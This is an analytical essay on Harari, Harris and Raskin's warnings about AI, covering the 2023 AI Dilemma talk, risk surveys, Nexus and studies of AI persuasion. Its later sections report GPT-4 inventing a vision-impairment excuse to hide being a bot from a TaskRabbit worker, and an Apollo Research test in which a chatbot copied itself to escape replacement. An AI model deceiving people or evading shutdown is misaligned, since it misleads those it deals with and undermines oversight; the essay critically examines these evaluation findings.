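# Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris on AI, Language and Manipulation

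## The AI Dilemma talk of March 2023 and its background

"The AI Dilemma" is a talk on the dangers of artificial intelligence that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave to invited audiences in New York, Washington and San Francisco in early 2023. They argued that AI had become dangerous in a new way because it had learned to use language, which people use to make their laws, religions, nations and friendships. Much of that idea came from their friend Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, and the three published a joint version in the New York Times on 24 March 2023. The recording of the San Francisco talk, the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), has had more than three million views on YouTube. Fact-checkers began examining it within weeks and found real mistakes, though they also made some of their own.

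Harris had worked at Google as a design ethicist. Raskin had been head of user experience at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, according to DWeb Camp (2023), and had co-founded the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. Together they had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that had until then worked mostly on social media, and many people knew them from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Harris later said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that in January 2023 he and Raskin interviewed about a hundred leading people in AI and turned what they heard into a presentation.

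A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its makers train it on an enormous quantity of writing by having it guess the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each guess, they adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right answer slightly more likely. The model picks up whatever helps it guess, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody programmed in. Once trained, it writes by guessing a word, adding it to the text and guessing again. Companies then train it further on human ratings of its answers, which turns the text predictor into something like an assistant. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first such assistant that most people encountered.

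Engagement is the time and attention that users give a product. Social media companies depend on advertising and earn more when people stay longer, so they design the software that ranks posts and videos to keep people using the product.

### The argument of the talk

Harris and Raskin spoke in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. According to The Singju Post's transcript, they began with three rules. The first is that whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Raskin said that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on the market, and then the jurist Louis Brandeis had to invent one. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because no single player can stop it by dropping out. The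 argument depends mostly on the third rule, which explains why the speakers did not single out a culprit and why they asked for collective remedies instead of better behaviour from individual companies.

Their example was social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI because the software behind a TikTok or YouTube feed is a simple AI that predicts what will keep a person scrolling. Harris said humanity lost, and listed addiction, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy among the results. The companies had truthfully said that their products gave people a voice and connected friends, but they left out the underlying competition for attention. By the time the damage was plain, politics, journalism and teenage social life all depended on the platforms, a dependence the speakers called entanglement. They called generative AI, which creates content where the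 older systems only selected it, the "second contact", and said society should act before it became entangled again.

The speakers presented their history of social media with more certainty than the evidence supports. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, objected in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that they asserted causation as fact, although research on social media is inconclusive and other causes are at work. Their argument about timing withstands much of this objection, because a regulator can accept that a product is easier to change before everyone relies on it without believing that social media feeds broke democracy.

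Harris then said the talk was "not the AGI apocalypse." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Raskin described the scenario in which such a system improves itself and carries out a careless wish at the cost of human lives. He called it a real concern but set it aside. The talk focused on the dangers of companies and ordinary bad actors using systems that already existed.

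Raskin attributed the sudden change in AI to the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that lets researchers treat almost anything as language. They can cut an image into patches, lay the patches in a row and train a model to predict a missing one. The same method works for sound, DNA and brain scans. Because fields that had been separate now shared a method, an advance in one helped the others. Raskin showed pictures that researchers had reconstructed from the brain activity of people looking at them, and Harris described a system that located people in a room from Wi-Fi signals alone. Computer code is also a language, and Raskin had got a GPT model to find a weakness in an email server's code and write a program to exploit it. Other software could continue a stranger's speech in the same voice from three seconds of audio. The speakers called such systems "Gollems", after the clay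 figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life.

The speakers reasoned that if a model can handle anything people express in symbols, it can handle the material of social life. Raskin quoted Harari as saying that AI is to the "virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Raskin also compared a persuasive non-human storyteller to a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that has no fix yet, in "the operating system of humanity". The prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election" follows directly from this reasoning.

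The talk then turned to abilities that nobody had planned. Raskin said that as engineers made models larger, the models kept failing at arithmetic until, at some size, they could do it. Others began answering questions in Persian after being trained to answer only in English. The speakers added that models had started to help improve their successors by generating their own training data and speeding up code. Their best evidence of how fast AI was advancing was a 2021 forecasting contest. Professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on a test of competition mathematics in four years, but it passed 50% in less than one.

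ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. Microsoft was putting a chatbot into the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had put one at the top of teenagers' chat lists. Harris and Raskin expected the old contest for attention to become a "race to intimacy", with AI systems practising persuasion against one another. By Harris's figures, thirty people were building AI for every one working on its safety.

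Harris and Raskin wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models, but did not ask anyone to stop research. They also wanted makers to have to show that a model is safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, rather than leaving citizens to show that it is dangerous. Raskin relayed two further proposals, that developers check the identity of customers before giving them a new model ("know your customer"), and that they pay for the damage if a model leaks and someone misuses it. He also wanted a televised discussion between laboratory heads and safety experts, like the one that followed the 1983 nuclear-war film *The Day After*.

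Harris responded to the objection that a slower West would lose to China by saying that reckless deployment weakens a democracy from within. Raskin added that Chinese developers learned a great deal from the models American companies released; Facebook's model had leaked online within days. Raskin's argument applies to published models, though, and does little to show that a company should delay a chatbot whose underlying model it keeps private.

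### The New York Times article

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) combines the two arguments in about a thousand words. Harari argues that language matters because people see the world through a "cultural cocoon" of stories, laws and art woven by other people, which a non-human intelligence could now weave. Harris and Raskin supply the mechanism, a market race among companies that have already lost control of one AI. The three connect these arguments through democracy, which they describe as a conversation that breaks down once something has hacked the language people hold it in.

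Adding the profit motive to the account of language strengthens the argument in one respect, because it explains why anyone would flood a culture with machine-made stories. But the article is also grander and less specific than the San Francisco talk, which has working examples, though oversold, and four fairly specific remedies. The article invokes godlike powers, Plato's cave and a "curtain of illusions" over all humanity. It calls for world leaders to gain time and upgrade "19th-century institutions", without saying how.

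### Half of AI researchers

The article opens with a question Harris had already used in the talk: would you board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing? Harris's version of the underlying claim was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI". This is an odd opening for a talk that sets AI takeover aside, and it became the most quoted part of the talk.

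The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, about 17%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the data behind the claim and found that only 162 people had answered the question about losing control, of whom 81 had put the chance at 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt repeated the count and called the claim false. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin divided 162 by the number of people contacted and got a response rate of 4%. When the technology journalist Kara Swisher raised the small sample with Harris in an interview, he answered "Don't trust one survey", according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023).

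The 4% is misleading. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the organisers kept the questionnaire short by giving most questions to a random fraction of respondents. Nearly all of the other 576 people never saw the question. The 162 who answered are a usable random sample of the 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. In 2022, 559 people also answered a broader question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction, and 48% of them gave a probability of 10% or more. In a television interview excerpted in *Video Link*, Raskin said that "nearly half" saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like extinction, which is accurate for the people who replied.

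The critics were right to object, but they should have focused on the wording rather than the sample size. The survey question asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the talk mentioned only extinction. The New York Times article restored the missing words but wrongly attributed the result to half of more than 700 people. Its paraphrase also fits a neighbouring question, which did not mention loss of control and had a median answer of 5%.

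Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. They received 2,778 replies and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table compares the results from the two years.

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Gave 10% or more, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, e.g. extinction | 559 | 48% | 2,704 | 38% |
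| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 149 | under half (median 5%) | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 50% | 661 | 51% |
| AI causes it within a hundred years | not asked | – | 655 | 41% |

The larger survey shows that the 81 people behind the original number were not outliers, but it drew other objections, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part because many were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of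 the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers had left out the conferences on AI ethics.

Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 replied, so the sample may overrepresent worried people. Grace has a good answer to this, which is that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. The complaint about framing is harder to answer, and the survey's own results support it. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the same chance on machines being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the dates are almost seventy years apart. People who answer this way are expressing a mood more than a forecast, and Grace herself advises treating the numbers as rough estimates.

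A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something likelier, so the numbers don't show that extinction is researchers' main worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher. Some researchers still give high estimates. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the uproar when Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. But the comparison with an aeroplane makes such estimates seem more precise than they are, because aircraft engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from the record of earlier crashes, and AI researchers have no such record.

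### Theory of mind and emergent abilities

One of Raskin's examples concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. He said that a GPT model had reached the level of a seven-year-old by January 2022 and almost that of a nine-year-old by November. The figures came from Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, who gave the models tests designed for children. In one test, a girl reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn but cannot see inside. A child who says that the girl thinks the bag contains chocolate has understood that other people can hold false beliefs.

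Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to these tests in 2023. He made the bag transparent, had the girl fill it herself, or made her unable to read. Each change should alter the answer, but the November 2022 model still predicted that she would believe the label. It had apparently learned the puzzle's usual form. Kosinski then made his own method stricter. In the version he published in 2024, a model earned credit for a task only if it also solved several control versions. Under that rule, the model that Raskin had compared to a nine-year-old solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people and found that it matched or outperformed them on false beliefs and hints but was worse at recognising a social blunder. Raskin was wrong about the model he described but roughly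 right about where the technology was heading, although these test scores don't establish a model's mental age.

The claim that abilities jump suddenly had better backing. The Center for Humane Technology listed *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper with dozens of examples, among the talk's sources. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded in 2023 that the scoring method can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability *p*, and receives credit only when all five are right. Its score is then *p*⁵. As *p* climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. In one large collection of tests,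 more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

That did not settle the matter, because Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at the level of chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even with gradual scoring. Still, "No one can actually predict" was too strong, since some results can be predicted. In its GPT-4 report, published the week after the talk, OpenAI described using much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. Users, however, notice a correct sum but not the partly correct answers that came before it. The smooth curve should therefore reassure someone deciding whether to release a model only if somebody was measuring the right thing beforehand.

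### Criti-hype and the Center's reply

The claim that held up worst was Harris's statement that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". The chemistry paper on the Center's source list instead describes chemists training GPT-3 further on chemical data. Soon after the talk, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry, which AI experts told Gizmodo was nonsense. A source told The Daily Beast that Murphy got the claim from Harris and Raskin's presentation.

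In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's boasts about its products but presents them as warnings. Weiss-Blatt applied the word to the talk, and it fits the claims about chemistry and the nine-year-old. It fits the argument about the race much less well, because companies can push a chatbot onto children's phones before anyone has tested it there, even if it has no mind or surprising talent.

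The Center returned to the talk on its podcast that May. The episode summary, Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), lists five errors that it attributes to others: that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that fast release is the only route to safety, that the race with China makes it impossible to slow down, that AI is "just a tool", and that the main danger is bad actors. The summary withdraws none of the disputed claims about the survey, theory of mind or chemistry. One of the five marks a change of position. In March Harris had been careful to say that the new models did not have goals of their own or act on their own in the world. By May the Center was warning that anyone could give GPT-4 a goal and have it make a plan and carry it out.

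## Harari's argument that language gives AI power, 2023 to 2026

Five weeks after the New York Times article, Harari made the case about language on his own, without Harris and Raskin's account of a market race. Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay that The Economist published on 28 April 2023, argued that AI could wreck a society without robots and without being conscious. His reasoning has five steps:

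1. Large numbers of strangers cooperate because they believe in the same fictions, such as money, gods, nations and human rights.
2. People create these fictions and keep them alive with language. They tell stories, write laws and copy out scriptures.
3. AI can now produce language, and may soon do it better than the average person.
4. Language moves people whether or not its author has feelings.
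5. AI can therefore reshape the institutions that people live by.

Harari first set out the idea of shared fictions in *Sapiens*, as Robyn Arianrhod, a mathematician and historian of science, points out in Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024). A few dozen people can cooperate because they know one another, but millions have to rely on things that exist only because many people believe in them. Harari calls these things "intersubjective". In *Café Economics* (2024), an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, his example was money. People can't eat a banknote, but a stranger will exchange bread for one because buyer and seller believe the same story. In *Sapiens* the example is the car maker Peugeot, which could lose every factory and employee and still exist, but which a judge could dissolve while its factories were still standing.

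The word "fiction" makes such things sound flimsier than they are. The philosopher John Searle had described them in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper (X) counts as money (Y) if a central bank issued it (C). The need for the right context is a problem for Harari's fifth step. A judge's words can dissolve Peugeot because the judge holds an office, so the same ruling from a chatbot would have no legal effect, even if it matched word for word.

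AI could get past this obstacle by persuading the people who hold the offices or the voters who choose them, or officials could hand their decisions over to it. The argument in the Economist essay depends almost entirely on persuasion. Harari imagined mass-produced political content, scriptures for new cults, and an AI adviser that people consult instead of newspapers and search engines.

The economist Pierre Lemieux took the danger seriously in a reply for Econlib, but a commenter objected that millions of people already produce political content every day for free. Lemieux answered that numbers matter, because a hundred million bots arguing for a claim would strengthen people's tendency to believe whatever comes easily to mind. The commenter replied that "Attention is scarce, not text". That is a good point about posts and articles, but a weaker one about chatbots, because a person who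 opens a conversation is already giving it their attention.

In their March article, the three writers warned that AI *can* hack civilisation's operating system, as Mollman (2023) reported in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*. Harari's April essay says that AI *has* hacked it, but his argument supports only the March claim. The essay's only example of a chatbot moving someone to act is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after declaring that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Harari concedes that, as far as anyone knows, humans wrote the messages behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, and the rest of his examples are things that "might" or "could" happen. Raskin's comparison with an unpatched software flaw was more accurate, since such a flaw allows an attack that may never come.

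### What "Nexus" adds

Harari's *Nexus* (September 2024) gives a fuller account of how institutions fail. It begins by rejecting what he calls the naive view of information, that more of it leads to truth and truth leads to wisdom. In his view, information mainly connects people, and can do so whether or not it is true. Manuals for hunting witches, for example, were among the first best-sellers of the printing press. He also argues that a holy book or a constitution holds a nation together better than an equation does.

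Harari then introduces AI as a new member of the network. A clay tablet recording a debt does nothing until a clerk reads it, and every earlier chain of information passed through a human being at some point. Computers can pass information to other computers and act on it. Harari's example, which Arianrhod repeats, is an Iranian surveillance system that recognises women without headscarves in private cars and texts them a threat within seconds, "with no time for any human to review and authorize the procedure". This is his most convincing case, but it depends very little on a mastery of language. The Iranian state had delegated part of a policeman's job to software, which didn't have to persuade anyone.

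The third addition is self-correction. Harari argues that democracies last because elections, courts and a free press let people find mistakes and reverse them, and that science lasts because researchers repeat one another's experiments. Totalitarian governments and churches with a book they consider infallible lack such mechanisms. This gives a usable test for any AI system, which is whether someone can notice its errors in time and overrule it. It also partly answers Lemieux, who had complained that Harari, in calling for a regulator like the one for drugs, trusted the state to protect people from robots when it might use them against people who disobey. The Iranian example shows that Harari shares this worry.

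His main proposal for democracies is a ban on bots that pose as people. In 2023 he had called for a rule requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, a New York Times essay adapted from the book, Harari (2024) argued that a citizen who debates politics with a disguised bot cannot persuade it, and that everything the citizen says helps the bot aim its next message. He would still allow AI to teach or give medical advice if it identified itself. He answered the objection that a ban would restrict free speech by saying that free speech is a right of humans.

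California has partly outlawed fake humans since July 2019, when a state law began to forbid using a bot that deceives people about being a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Harari was therefore not quite right that nobody had bothered to outlaw fake humans before the rise of AI. A more serious problem is that the ban would not have helped in his favourite case, because Lemoine worked on LaMDA and knew it was a program. A ban would do the most good against networks of fake social media accounts, but their operators are the people least likely to obey it.

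### The CAPTCHA test

Harari's most frequent example of a chatbot manipulating someone comes from a safety test of GPT-4. In his telling, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle of warped letters or pictures that websites use to try to keep bots out, so it asked a human worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker wondered whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concluded that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a theory of mind and could manipulate people to reach its goals.

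The test log in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a rather different account. The researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. The worker opened the account without asking who Mary was.

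The model then tried to log in to 2Captcha and met another puzzle. It proposed delegating this to a second copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, and asked whether it was dealing with a robot only after the site produced another. Without a hint from the researcher, the model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The worker accepted the excuse and sent an answer. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the puzzle had expired by the time it returned to the login page, and GPT-4 never logged in.

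Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who had checked the extinction survey, pointed out how much help the model received. In *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, thinkingaides adds that the model had finished the job it was hired out to do before anyone questioned its identity. The Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls Harari's version "wildly misleading", though the magazine corrected its own description of the human help four days after publication.

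Harari's version closely follows OpenAI's published summary, which left out the prompts and the hint. But the full log had been public for about a year when *Nexus* came out. Konch (2025), in a favourable review of *Nexus* in the academic journal *AI & Society*, repeats the story as a striking example of deception, and Arianrhod mentions it without comment.

Harari's best defence is that nobody told GPT-4 to lie. *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, disputes even this, arguing that the model never tried to fool anyone and merely generated half of a story about an AI that does. The difference matters a good deal for predicting what the model will do, though it would hardly matter to the worker, who believed what he read. A system that continues stories will lie when the story calls for a lie, and here the researchers had written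 most of the story, beginning with a false name. Blind people's trouble with CAPTCHAs is also a common subject online, so the excuse is about the most likely one a text predictor could produce. The excuse is much weaker evidence of theory of mind than the controlled comparisons between GPT-4 and people.

The complaint about human help applies less to today's AI. Agents that operate a browser on their own are now ordinary products, and no researcher has to click for them or correct them each time they reach a login page. Harari was wrong about what GPT-4 did in early 2023, but AI systems have since gained the abilities he attributed to it.

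### Agents and words in 2026

In 2026 Harari put more weight on the claim that AI is an agent than on shared fictions. He explained the difference between a tool and an agent in *Yuval Noah Harari*, a July interview for El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026). A tool can be very dangerous, he said, but it makes no decisions. A knife cannot choose between murder and salad, and nuclear energy cannot choose between a power station and a bomb. An agent makes decisions, so a drone guided by AI could pick which building to hit. An agent also invents, as Google's AlphaGo did in 2016 when it beat the world champion at the board game Go by playing in a way no human had.

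A machine can decide and invent in this sense without wanting anything. AlphaGo's makers chose its goal, winning at Go, and it found new ways to reach that goal. Somebody also has to set the drone's criteria. So the distinction does not relieve the makers of responsibility, though talk of machines deciding for themselves can seem to. It does mean that they cannot tell what a system will do just from the purpose they built it for. Harari is right to drop the old comparison with printing presses, which fails in this respect.

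His other theme of the year was AI's skill with words. Marr quotes him telling the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January that AI is already better than many people at putting words in order and that "therefore, anything made of words will be taken over by AI." Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* says he included laws, books and religions in this, but left non-verbal feeling and bodily wisdom to humans. He repeated the claim in London on 5 October, at an event with the Nobel-winning journalist Maria Ressa. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that a religion in which a text controls everything is open to takeover by whatever handles the text best, and that believers should ask what they are "beyond the words".

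The "therefore" skips the same step as the Economist essay. Computers have played better chess than any human for about two decades, yet people still write the rules, run the tournaments and crown the champions. Similarly, a chatbot may know the Talmud better than any rabbi without any congregation treating its rulings as binding. Harari can answer that this kind of authority depends on what believers accept, and that believers can change their minds. That is true, but it makes the takeover something people might choose, so "will" is too certain.

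He seems to partly agree. In London he said that humans are still in control and can remain so if they decide well. He did not want AI stopped, because existing systems can do much good in medicine and transport. He opposed a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and called that race "ideological, almost religious". He objected because history and evolution offer no case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one: "Chickens don't control humans." Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shares Harari's fears, has offered a counterexample, the baby that controls its mother. It is not very comforting, since evolution shaped mothers to respond to babies and nothing comparable has shaped AI to respond to people. Still, there is a case for caution even without a universal law about intelligence, because nobody has shown how to keep such a system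 under control.

### Objections to the history

Historians and reviewers have sharply criticised Harari's account of the past. The historian Niall Ferguson accuses him of "shallow scholarship" in *The Doom Nexus* (2025). *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives the most detailed example. Harari attributes the fall of the Roman Republic to poor information networks and neglects failed land reform and political brinkmanship. The reviewer argues that the networks were, if anything, too good, because Julius Caesar sent his *Commentaries* from Gaul to stay popular in Rome, and his fame helped to make him dictator. The reviewer also objects that Harari defines science by institutions that reward scepticism, a definition that would equally fit a moral philosophy department.

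Both points are fair, but they have little bearing on the argument about AI, which rests only on the assumption that political order depends on who controls the flow of information. Caesar's dispatches illustrate that assumption well. The errors do damage Harari's credibility as a forecaster, because readers have to take his predictions largely on trust.

Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist, made a related complaint before ChatGPT existed. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), she accused him of sacrificing science for sensationalism and of filling his books with errors. His forecasting record gives her some support. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he wrote that the era when humankind stood helpless before natural epidemics was "probably over". Harari can say that he labels his speculations, and in *Nexus* he does, but his headline claims of 2023 and 2026,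 "has hacked" and "will be taken over", have no such label.

Arianrhod is gentler and finds the historical view fresh, but she notes that he chooses anecdotes to suit his case and passes over recent technical progress in understanding AI and proposals for guardrails. Konch reads him as cautiously optimistic and welcomes his call for regulation.

In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), Northwestern University historian Daniel Immerwahr questions whether such an alarming warning helps anyone avoid the danger. He calls Harari "Silicon Valley's ideal of what a chatbot should be" for reducing all of history to bullet points. Immerwahr grants, as quoted in The Week, that Harari "writes well at the scale of the species". But that scale is also the problem, because a story about "humans" and "AI" gives no company, ministry or voter anything in particular to do. Harari's best reply is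 the ban on disguised bots, which a parliament could pass. Reason's reviewer seems right, though, that the ban is oddly small beside the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

### Objections to the claims about AI

Reason's reviewer also thinks Harari underrates people. QAnon appealed to a subset of Americans already disposed to believe in wild conspiracies, and it does not follow that AI-written ideologies would win over nearly everyone. Harari had partly conceded this in his New York Times essay, writing that people differ in how easily bots can manipulate them and that the harm would fall mostly on the weakest. This claim is more believable than the one about civilisation, but much narrower. To support the broader claim, he would need to show either that a manipulated minority can bring down institutions or that most people are easier to influence than they think.

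The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna raise a different objection in *The AI Con* (2025), which attacks the habit of treating text generators as minds. People who read fluent text automatically imagine someone who meant it. A language model's text triggers that reflex, though the model means nothing by it, and companies profit when the public mistakes the result for intelligence. This objection has little force against the Economist essay, because Harari said there that AI shows no sign of consciousness and that fake intimacy works without it. The reflex to see minds in text would explain why such intimacy works, the fourth step in his argument.

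They weaken his later claims much more. In Davos he claimed that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and have learned to lie. Quanta Magazine's essay examines a similar story Hinton tells, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had planted a company email that announced the shutdown and indicated how it might escape. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argues in the same essay that only a system that must keep itself going, as a living body must, can care about surviving; a language model stays the same whatever it writes.

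Hinton replied that any capable agent will work out that it must survive to reach the goals people give it. Mitchell considers this an old and mistaken assumption about intelligence. Someone sent to fetch coffee, she argues, does not start gathering all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. Her comparison is reasonable for people, who have many other concerns, but it is less reassuring about software told to pursue only one goal, as in Apollo's test.

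AI agents have also weakened one of Mitchell's own contrasts. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she describes humans as "active seekers of information" and language models as passive predictors of the next fragment of text. That is still a fair description of how a model learns, but when a developer runs the model in a loop with a search engine and other tools, the whole system looks for information and acts on what it finds. Harari's argument didn't require him to take a position on whether such a system wants anything. Mitchell herself told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

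## Elections and persuasion experiments, 2023 to 2026

Harari, Harris and Raskin all expected AI to gain power over people by persuading them, and some of their forecasts were specific enough to check. In the San Francisco talk, Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election." According to The Singju Post's transcript, he mainly meant that humans would stay on as figureheads while the side with "the greater compute power" won, not that an AI would run for president. Campaigns had been testing different messages on voters since about 2012. Raskin expected AI to write the messages as well, test them on the whole population and run bots that would spend "the next six years" building relationships with voters to persuade them. That part of the forecast runs until 2029.

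In the passages of his Economist essay that Econlib quotes, Harari asked readers to imagine how tools that mass-produce political content, fake news and "scriptures for new cults" would affect the 2024 presidential race. He was more tentative about the cults, writing that "in future we might see" them.

These forecasts combine three claims that need different evidence: AI persuades as well as people do, it persuades better than any person, and it could gain power through persuasion alone. Researchers have since found strong evidence that AI can persuade as well as people and, in written conversation, better than experts, but they have hardly begun to test the claim about power.

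### Fakes in the elections of 2024

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier responded to the forecast that AI would mass-produce misinformation. They argued that a shortage of false stories had never limited their influence. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads. Most people see little of it, and the minority who see a lot tend to seek it out because it suits their politics, so a larger supply need not increase belief in it. Better quality adds little either, since a false caption on a real photograph can already mislead people.

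In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases from the 2024 elections around the world that the magazine Wired had collected. Half involved no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, they judged that forgers could have made equally misleading material cheaply without AI. Their review is strong evidence against the idea that fakes decided the 2024 elections. It provides little evidence about private persuasion, because the collection contains no conversations with chatbots.

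Campaigns can also use AI openly to make their own ads. Their spending on these ads doesn't show whether the ads change votes. A campaign may choose them only because they are cheap to make, and would have paid to promote ads with human actors too. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to show some voters an AI-made ad and similar voters a conventional ad with the same message, then compare their opinions.

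Persuasion through conversation is harder for the sceptics to dismiss. The Econlib commenter who had said that attention is scarce also asked how a bot would get to talk to him, since he does not answer calls from unknown numbers. Another reader replied that a fair number of people answer "wrong number" texts from swindlers and keep chatting until they lose a lot of money.

### Chatbots against ordinary people

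Early AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing people's attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing their intentions.

Large language models could also argue with one person at length. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in the journal *Science* that they had asked 2,190 American believers in conspiracy theories to explain their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against their beliefs for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Of the experimental results, this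 comes closest to Harari's forecast about cults, though it is still far from showing that AI can form a religious community.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared GPT-4 with people. Each of the 900 participants spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, with either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

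GPT-4 with the personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no data. This means that when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

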